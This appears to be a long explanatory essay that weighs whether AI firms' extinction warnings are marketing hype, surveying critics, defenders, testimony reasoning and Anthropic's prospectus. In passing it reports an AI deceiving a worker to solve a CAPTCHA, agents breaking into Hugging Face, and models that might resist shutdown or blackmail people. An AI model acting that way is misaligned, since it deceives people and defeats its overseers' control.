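Some critics allege deceit. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, told Popular Science that the May statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con, but also say that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. An accusation of deceit needs evidence of what people privately think. The milder charge depends instead on whether the warnings help the companies.

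Calling a warning hype also means saying that it exaggerates. Seymour thinks the exaggeration comes from how the extinction argument uses the word "goal". In his view, a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe a model as if it had goals because this predicts its behavior well in the situations they have tested, but "goal" is then only a name for a regular pattern in that behavior. He says people who make the extinction argument treat the pattern as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on, and that criti-hype exploits this mistake.

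This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a machine with private wishes. But MIRI counts a machine as having a goal if it keeps working towards a result, so the objection works against MIRI only if Seymour is also right that a language model has no "active persistence over time".

Bender testified to Congress that people use their own understanding when they translate a text or write computer code, so they tend to assume that a machine that does these things understands too. She warned that anyone who forgets how much of a text's meaning comes from the reader may end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms".

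### Fear as advertising

In the week of the pause letter, Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that talk of the apocalypse suited Altman's marketing strategy. Techdirt quotes him as saying that a company needn't worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others are part of a sales pitch to investors, "intentional or not", though they can also be true. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he points out that the pause letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are now considering stock-market launches at around a trillion dollars each, while AI remains extremely expensive and its business model speculative. He argues that the most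 valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can end the human race, which could surely also do routine office work.

Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. They promote themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, and some show AI organizing a book club or helping with a eulogy. Advertising aimed at ordinary customers is evidently much cosier than the warnings. The claim that the warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible if their target is investors and governments, who are deciding how much the technology as a whole matters, than if it is someone choosing an email assistant.

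Calo describes how fear could persuade such people. Few businesses will buy a chatbot because it might destroy the world, but the warnings may convince them that AI is enormously important and make them worry about being left behind. Governments may worry that China will get ahead. This fits Bender and Hanna's definition of hype, in which the seller makes people feel they must buy or invest as early as possible or miss out. Calo infers the companies' motives from what they stand to gain, so the motives are plausible but unproven.

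Some critics see the same sales pitch in the companies' safety documents. A developer often publishes a "system card" with a new model, describing its training, failures and safety tests. The GPT-4 card reports that the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Harari, the historian who signed the pause letter, has told the story almost as the card does. The article compares system cards to the list of side effects in a drug commercial, but notes that AI companies publish theirs voluntarily. It suggests they do so because outsiders then repeat the stories, which promotes the companies better than paid advertising could.

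Critics often cite GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over the following months and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks weak, and critics think later launches repeated its pattern of an alarming announcement, heavy publicity and then the product's release.

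But the danger OpenAI warned about in 2019 was that people would misuse its model, which is a much smaller danger than extinction. A company that really was unsure what its model would do might also have released it in stages. The episode shows that caution can bring publicity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was cautious to get publicity.

### Remote danger and present harm

The pause letter's first citation was the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who were among the letter's sharpest critics. They responded on March 31 in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic images and text, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also said the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing, including the exploitation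 of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gave an example of harm that the letter didn't acknowledge. Contractors in Kenya had earned poverty-level wages for reviewing graphic material to improve ChatGPT.

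Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, that worries from science fiction had "sucked up the oxygen". They thought even the proposed pause was a feel-good distraction that let people avoid harder questions, such as whether to tax AI companies and spend the money on the arts to compensate artists.

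Calo argues that a company might prefer to focus on the remote danger because addressing it would cost less. Reducing bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use would take staff and money, an expense shareholders dislike, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. He expects "mitigating the risk of extinction" to mean vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer scientists. He also anticipates Hendrycks's reply that societies can deal with both kinds of risk. Calo accepts this in theory but says that money and attention are limited, and that the signatories of the May statement seemed to admit this when they called reducing the risk of extinction a "priority".

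Bender and Hanna's example is a US Senate forum in late 2023, which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI causing catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) an imaginary metric that lets powerful people see themselves as heroes while they ignore people AI has already hurt. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his driving-licence photo to a video of someone else stealing. In 2023 the same police force held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. Bender and Hanna also describe apps that schoolchildren use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and a system called "The Gospel" that helped the Israeli military greatly increase the number of targets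 it chose in Gaza.

These cases show that present harms are serious. They are weaker evidence that warnings of extinction distract from those harms, since police arrested Williams three years before either of the 2023 letters. To show that talk of extinction makes such harms worse, critics would need evidence that lawmakers and reporters would otherwise have done more about them.

Another argument is that exaggerating what AI can do causes harm in itself, whether or not attention is scarce. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that such exaggeration has encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it is ready, and makes them more likely to accept its mistakes. DAIR had similarly warned that talk of powerful digital minds lures people into trusting ChatGPT's output.

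Stories about dangerous machines can also shift the blame. Many reports of the Hugging Face attack said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", which Ball compares to calling it a silicon serial killer. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She concluded that the company "did not have proper security measures in place". Careless security and a model that exploits it can both be dangerous, but blaming the model takes pressure off the company.

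### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer the rules meant to restrain them. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported such a suspicion from the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for more regulation. The newspaper added that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it. The center did not immediately respond to a question about its funding.

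PC Gamer described how extinction warnings could benefit established companies. If governments believe that AI could end the world, they may impose strict conditions on anyone who wants to build it. Google and Microsoft could help shape those conditions, while a start-up might find it harder to enter the business.

Other critics expect the warnings to loosen regulation instead. Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that doomsday stories frighten lawmakers into accepting bad laws that will free rich men "from oversight, ethics, and accountability". Calo thinks politicians who believe AI is that powerful may refuse to let regulation slow America down in a race with China. He found it telling that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if European regulations became too burdensome.

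The two predictions need different evidence. A licence that only large companies can afford would support PC Gamer's suspicion, and a law that exempted the whole industry from liability would support Bode's. Either could be true of a particular bill, but a general claim that companies want regulation, or want to avoid it, isn't enough to determine which.

Critics of the pause letter suspected different beneficiaries, because the heads of the leading labs hadn't signed it. Spinellis's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a ban on training models stronger than GPT-4, which was thought to be the strongest, would mainly have held back OpenAI while other companies improved their own models. Many of the signatories worked for such companies. Musk, who signed, was soon reported to be backing a rival to ChatGPT. His foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute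 (FLI), according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The article quotes Margaret Mitchell's complaint that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI".

The March letter would have hurt OpenAI, while the May statement supposedly helped it. Both suspicions could be right, but not as parts of a single plan by "the AI industry", whose members were competing with one another.

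### Heroes, believers and experts

The fourth version of the charge is about status and belief more than money. Philip Ball thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who create technologies that most people can't understand, and that these men now seem to believe the myth themselves. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he says they imply that AI is so dangerous precisely because their special genius produced it. Rushkoff similarly wrote that the signatories of the May statement were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", which he called a form of bluffing.

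The belief that AI is dangerous can also justify building it. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. The reasoning is that if careful, well-meaning people don't build it, worse people will, and the greater the danger, the more important it is that the right people get there first. Someone can therefore sincerely fear AI and conclude that he ought to build it. This is another explanation for why companies warn about their own products, and it doesn't assume greed or deceit.

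DAIR traced the pause letter to an ideology called longtermism. Longtermists hold that protecting the very long-term future, which may contain far more people than are alive today, is among the most important things anyone can do. DAIR called this ideology dangerous because it ignores people whom AI harms now, and linked the Future of Life Institute to hopes of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had helped create the danger they now feared by promoting human-level AI as a saviour. Billionaires had believed them and funded companies to build it, Torres said, "and then suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly". Longtermism may explain why the letter's writers chose this danger over others, whether or not they were right about it.

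Ball also blames reporters. The alarm began in September 2026 with a resignation post by Coxon, whom Ball describes as a 27-year-old junior researcher. Ball was dismayed that reporters rarely examined where the claims came from and mostly assumed that people who make AI must know best. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, because anyone could have told the same story without working at a lab. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of more than 10 per cent. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton defended the figure on the programme.

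Ball therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing of the debate rather than argue over probabilities. He cites Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus has similarly questioned what the labs' technical expertise qualifies them to predict. DAIR wanted immigrants, artists, gig workers and the people who filter chatbots' output to have a say too. It also rejected the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to AI, arguing that companies chose to race for profit and could choose otherwise.

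Ball's complaint about reporters applies to promises about AI as well as warnings. Demis Hassabis, also a Nobel laureate, has predicted that AI could eliminate all disease within about a decade. Ball says people who actually develop drugs respond to the forecast by staring into the distance.

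## How the charge of hype is answered

Yudkowsky and Soares share much of the critics' distrust of AI executives but reject the charge of hype. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with "No". Other defenders of the warnings point to when they began, who else gives them and how they hurt the companies. Some left-wing critics of AI reject the extinction argument entirely but also think "hype" is the wrong complaint to make about the industry.

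### Profit and truth

The website's main answer is that a company's motives do not affect how a superintelligence would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to ask instead whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence. They say nobody can settle that "by arguing back and forth about the schemes of corporate executives".

People who deny the danger can also have a financial interest in what they say. Jensen Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in July 2026. In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" But Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang sells more chips if AI keeps growing and governments leave it alone.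 Anyone who ignores Amodei's warning because he sells AI should ignore Huang's reassurance for the same reason, and would then learn nothing about the danger from either of them.

Most people, however, will never work through the argument about gradient descent and instrumental goals, so they rely on somebody who has. Someone who believes Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent because Hubinger works at Anthropic is trusting his word, and it is sensible to ask what he stands to gain if people believe it.

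Yudkowsky and Soares concede that we can learn from motives "a little about how much to trust the CEOs". On the same web page, they also appeal to witnesses, mentioning a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, a few whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers. When a defence depends on who is giving the warning, that person's motives become relevant again.

### A worked illustration of testimony

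Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and then hears a warning. How far she should change her mind depends on how much likelier the speaker was to give that warning if the danger is real than if it isn't.

The numbers here are invented. An executive who profits from warnings would give one 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. A retired scientist with nothing to gain is more reluctant to give a warning, and would do so 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't.

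| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Retired scientist | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

The last column can be worked out by counting cases in 1,000 possible worlds, of which 100 are dangerous. The executive warns in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 540 of the 900 safe ones, so 90 of the 630 worlds with his warning, or about 14 per cent, are dangerous. The scientist warns in 60 dangerous worlds and 90 safe ones, so 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent, are dangerous. The same calculation is quicker with odds. The listener starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies by the ratio, which gives 1.5 to 9 for the executive and 6 to 9 for the scientist.

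The executive's warning is evidence for the danger because he is somewhat likelier to give it if the danger is real, but it is weak evidence because he would probably have given it anyway. If he would give the same warning whatever the facts were, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the listener's estimate should stay at 10 per cent. A critic who moves from "he profits from saying this" to "this is false" makes the further mistake of treating an unreliable warning as evidence against the danger.

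A company's warning could count against the danger if the company hid the dangers it believed in, for fear of lawsuits or regulation, and talked only about those it thought imaginary. Suppose it would warn 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 90 per cent if it weren't. A listener who had put the chance that the danger was real at 10 per cent should then lower it to about 7. Calo's suspicion that companies talk about extinction because present harms would cost more to fix is close to this argument. But he would need evidence that the companies privately think extinction unlikely, and a profit motive alone doesn't show that.

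The limited evidence about private beliefs counts against the version of the charge that alleges deceit. Coxon, a former employee whose account is the only one cited here, wrote in a passage quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If they were only advertising, they would express fear to the press and sound calmer in private.

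Sincerity isn't enough to make a warning strong evidence, because the ratio also depends on what the speaker knows. An honest person who can't tell whether the danger is real will be about as likely to warn of it whether or not it is. Alex Kantrowitz makes this point in his newsletter, Big Technology. He believes that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid, but he calls their percentages guesswork and tells readers not to "mistake their confidence for knowledge".

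### Warnings older than the companies

Warnings about superhuman AI are older than the companies that supposedly profit from them. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Yudkowsky was writing about superhuman AI before DeepMind, the oldest of the frontier labs, was founded. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI.

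Yudkowsky and Soares say they also told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they spoke to Amodei too, before he joined OpenAI, and advised him against his push to build ever larger AI systems. That push later led to large language models.

David Krueger, who had suggested the format of the 2023 extinction statement, rejected the charge of hype before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to openparliament.ca, he called the claim that extinction risk is a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", saying that he had been in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and that the concerns go back decades.

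The dates refute the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, but not the more common claim that the companies found an existing fear useful. A company can exaggerate a danger it didn't invent, and Krueger himself allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate the risks to "hype up their product".

The people who gave the early warnings were also closer to the industry than this defence suggests. Salon (2024) argues that their papers, books and blog posts popularised the idea of human-level AI and that many of them went on to work for the leading companies, and concludes that they have done more to speed up AI than the people who openly want to speed it up. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, the moment when machines overtake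 people and change becomes too fast to follow. He influenced the early AI investments of the billionaire investor Peter Thiel, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped put the company in touch with Thiel.

This history is awkward for Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to stop the AI race. But it is poor evidence that he was selling anything, because he changed his mind and has spent years asking people not to build what he once wanted. It does show that the people who warned about AI and the people who built it were never two separate groups, so people could sincerely hold an idea that also attracted money.

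Altman is the hardest case. He wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. The journalist Garrison Lovely defended the warnings in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). A commenter replied that Altman seemed to have hyped the risk of extinction to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once that served him better. Lovely largely agreed, but guessed that Altman was sincere in 2015, because Bostrom's book had come out the year before and the view fitted what else was known about him. The dates fit both explanations.

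Early warnings also have a weakness as evidence. No large language models existed in 1965 or 2014, so nobody could have been promoting one, but nobody could study one either. The early writers had to argue from general principles, and Collier has complained that Yudkowsky reached his conclusion before he had the reasons he gives for it today.

### Witnesses with nothing to sell

Many people who warn about extinction have no stake in an AI company. If Anyone Builds It mentions academics, members of Congress, the late Pope and Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. In 2023 Khan said she had to "stay an optimist" and put the chance at "Maybe, like, 15 percent". The website says she meant the chance that AI will kill us all. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. The LessWrong post also names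 Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares to speak out.

Belief in the danger is therefore not limited to people with something to sell. These witnesses add more to the evidence if they formed their views independently. In the illustration, the retired scientist's warning raised the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to 40. If a second scientist with the same ratio of 6 had investigated the question separately, his warning would raise it to 80 per cent. If he were only repeating what the first had said, her estimate should stay at 40.

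Khan is a lawyer, and she gave her figure as an offhand guess, presumably based on what AI researchers had said about the danger. Her answer carries some weight because it shows that an official with no AI products to sell found their warnings credible, but she isn't an independent source of knowledge about AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, openly attributes his view to scientists. In a clip played on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast presented by Bender and Hanna, he warned that humanity could lose control of AI that becomes smarter than people, "as many scientists believe will happen", and added that this was "not just Bernie Sanders talking". A listener who has already taken those scientists' views into account shouldn't count them again when Sanders cites them.

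Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio can examine the argument for themselves, so they make better witnesses than Khan or Sanders. But many of the researchers inside the labs come from the same circle. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls it "a very, very strange niche community" whose members compare their personal probabilities of extinction without any real way to estimate them. Agreement among colleagues who have read the same books and heard one another's estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently.

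A specialist who heard the argument from a colleague may still add evidence by agreeing with it, if she has looked hard for mistakes and found none. If her agreement is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, even allowing for what her colleague told her, it raises a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 40 per cent to 50.

An appeal to expert opinion also has to count the experts who disagree. Lovely wrote that the top researchers say nobody can reliably control a superintelligence, and linked to a paper with 24 authors. A commenter objected that the 24 were not a representative sample and included a psychologist and a medieval historian. Lovely answered that Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever are the three most cited AI researchers, and that an OpenAI announcement from Sutskever's time there described the superintelligence problem as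 unsolved. He ranked LeCun, who isn't worried, fourth, so an argument from citations is also a reason to listen to LeCun.

People who own no shares in a company can still have other motives. Kantrowitz says that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though he thinks this doesn't invalidate what they say. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that there are "incentives for doomsaying" even among people who know the subject well. These rewards might explain why someone gives interviews, but they are a less convincing explanation for someone like Kokotajlo, who was ready to give up a fortune first.

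### What a warning costs the company

One answer to the charge of hype is that warning of extinction is a poor way to sell a product. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman from the Cursed Microwave company. The microwave cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family, and the company estimates a 2 to 25 per cent chance that its microwaves will destroy the human race. Smith says he would see the man out and call the FBI, and he thinks the pitch from OpenAI and Anthropic is only slightly milder. Business Today, summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, similarly calls such warnings "hardly an obvious marketing strategy".

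In 2023 Kantrowitz suspected that the extinction statement was connected with executives' lobbying. But in September 2026 he argued that the latest warnings were bad for business, and that if the Anthropic researchers' posts were a marketing attempt, they were "a massive failure". AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the posts to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public.

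His argument is strongest if the audience is customers or legislators. Investors may react differently. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts about the warnings that same week. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the end of civilization didn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow" (the tour on which a company courts investors before first selling shares to the public).

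Singh's reasoning supports Serazio's view that alarm can also be advertising, but it applies much better to hacking than to extinction. A bank that fears AI-equipped hackers can buy an AI system to stop them, but no such product would protect it from extinction. A government that really expected extinction might also shut the seller down. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors fear talk of doom could backfire by leading the White House to take a share of the company, which would reduce the value of their own shares.

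Huang has said both that fear creates demand and that constant talk about the end of the world is "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang is begging you to stop being so negative about AI* replied that companies undoubtedly use such risks as marketing, since a dangerous product seems full of potential and its makers can claim that they must keep control of it. Fear could attract some buyers and put off others, so anyone who says that the warnings are profitable has to identify which buyers the profit comes from.

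Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the legal document for people thinking of buying its shares, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, risks take up 80 of its 261 pages and the description of the business only 48. But the law requires companies to disclose such risks, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out. The passage is weak evidence of either a publicity stunt or unusual honesty, since a careful lawyer would include even a remote risk.

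Analysts welcomed the openness, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. Investors might at first demand a higher return for the extra risk, but James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would do more good than harm in the long run, because they show that the managers know the risks. Kantrowitz had thought the September warnings could hurt the labs' plans to go public, but Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading in November. The warnings therefore didn't ruin the sale, though the rise doesn't show that they helped it.

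The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that people, especially educated or sceptical ones, find an argument more convincing if the person making it admits its weaknesses. That may well explain why a company lists its chatbot's errors, but it is less clear that the technique still works when the admitted weakness is that the product might kill its customers.

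The LessWrong post suggests two tests of whether warnings are advertising. First, if warnings worked as advertising, every AI company would use them, but Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek don't. Lovely similarly found in 2024 that most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the risk of extinction or avoided the subject. Second, if warnings attracted investors, companies would give more of them when raising money, but Amodei published a very hopeful essay in 2024 while Anthropic was raising money.

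Neither test is decisive. Meta has released models for anyone to download, so it has more to fear from safety rules than companies that keep their models private, and a pitch that helps those companies could hurt Meta. The timing also looked different in 2026, when Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took the post for either a disastrous blunder or calculated fear marketing. If it was hard to tell which, the benefit to Anthropic can't have been obvious.

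A company's spending on safety is better evidence of what it believes than anything it says, because a company that didn't believe in the danger could save the money. The LessWrong post counts delayed releases and safety research as such evidence. But customers also want AI that doesn't misbehave, and Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems, so safety spending may partly be an ordinary investment in the product.

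Krueger offered the Canadian committee an explanation for why executives both warn about AI and sell it. He thinks they are desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them. They would like someone to step in and end the race, but they don't believe anyone can. They also want to make "tons of money", and they tell themselves that somebody else will build it if they don't. If he is right, an executive's desire to get rich doesn't prove that he isn't frightened.

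### Critics on the left who reject the word "hype"

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote the book *Why We Fear AI*, object to the charge of hype because they think it is too kind to the industry. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. They include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among criticisms of hype. They admire many of the people who make such criticisms, but think almost all the harm would continue even if all the exaggeration stopped.

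One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions the government dislikes. The software is bound to pick out some of the wrong people. A critic of hype would call that a failure, but they think it suits the government's aim of deporting more people and frightening the rest into silence, because an unpredictable system makes everyone feel at risk.

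Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about work. An employer who threatens to replace staff with AI can hold down their pay even if the AI would do the job worse, much as cheap furniture and clothing took customers away from better products. Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of mass automation are advertising, but say the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, while workers hear it as a threat.

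Seymour argues in Jacobin that extinction warnings are a sales pitch that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Blix and Glimmer are just as worried about that damage, but they think exposing a sales pitch is only a first step, because a lie can still reveal what powerful people are trying to do.

Blix and Glimmer undermine the habit of dismissing a statement about AI once it turns out to be an advertisement. None of this supports the claim that AI will kill everyone, and they deny that language models can think, want things or scheme. Their reasoning also applies to accidents they don't discuss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they "wanted" anything in Seymour's sense, and a critic who has argued only that such systems are overrated will be badly prepared to say how to restrain them.

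In September 2026, critics, mostly left-leaning, responded to Coxon by saying that they didn't believe it and that the companies were just trying to scare people. Talking Points Memo shares much of their suspicion, but thought the response fitted too easily with what the critics already believed.

The charge of hype is also no longer mainly a left-wing one. Lovely noted in 2024 that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up versions of it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Trump has called the labs' fears "a hoax". Politicians who want to leave AI companies alone can use the charge, as can critics who want to restrain them.

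Sanders has tried to combine criticism of the AI companies with a warning about their product. He says the richest and most powerful people in the world are building "a runaway train with no brakes". On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender said it was "so terrible" that Sanders was talking this way, and her guest Nathalie Maréchal described his "descent into doomerism". But Sanders and his critics on the podcast agree that a few very rich men have too much power over AI, and that view is compatible with believing the danger is real.

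## Whether the risk is stated openly

Defenders of the warnings often add that nobody is hiding the risk, because the people who build AI say openly that it could kill everyone. Quotations supporting this are easy to find, but an executive who is frank on his blog can be vague in front of a Senate committee, and the voters and customers affected may never see the blog. The exact wording also matters, because "this could go badly", "people could lose control" and "everyone could die" are different warnings, and headline writers tend to report all three as the last.

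### What the executives have said

Altman stated the risk most plainly before he had an AI company to run. His February 2015 essay called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He explained that such a machine wouldn't have to be evil to kill us all. It might not care about people, and use the resources they depend on for some other goal. MIRI makes the same argument at greater length. Altman clearly meant extinction, because he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. That June he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

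Altman was less direct about the risk once OpenAI was famous. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, who was testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. It was only after this that Altman said the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the written list of concerns he gave Congress that year also left out the threat to humanity's survival.

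Altman's view was already public. The senator had his essay in hand, and two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. But he didn't state the idea to legislators himself, even when one of them quoted it to him. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. The only specific drawback he named in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" was disruption to jobs. By early September 2026 his tone had changed again, and he and other OpenAI leaders were warning that AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

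At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he was thinking of severe misuse and harm that destabilises whole societies as well as extinction, though many people quote the figure as his probability of extinction. His estimate for extinction alone could be close to 25 per cent or far lower.

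Amodei told Big Technology that year, in *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems grew more powerful. He was talking mainly about how fast AI was improving. In a November 2025 television interview, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he worried about the unknowns. He answered that Anthropic was thinking about economic effects, misuse and "losing control of the model", according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. The most shocking claim Cooper put to him was that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs.

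Other heads of AI companies range from blunt to noncommittal. Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Hassabis signed the extinction statement but prefers not to give a number, saying only that the risk isn't zero. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical".

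In November 2026, in a striking change for Meta, Alexandr Wang announced in a post that superintelligence was arriving and warned that people could lose control of an AI that improves itself. He wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, though he described a loss of control rather than extinction. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who broadly agreed with the post but noticed that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down, or that a government should make it do so.

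### What Anthropic told investors

Executives can choose what to mention in an interview, but a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what might go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had 38 pages of risks in a filing of more than 250. A month earlier, Reuters reporters who had seen a draft of Anthropic's prospectus wrote in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) that few public companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

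The word in the prospectus is "existential", not "extinction", and the term also covers outcomes that people survive. Anthropic attaches the danger to AI that lacks adequate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses it, turns it into a weapon or lets it act with great autonomy. Other passages are more specific:

- Models might resist shutdown, or blackmail people to keep themselves running.
- A model that helps to build its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".
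- AI could advance faster than the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.
- The damage from one catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

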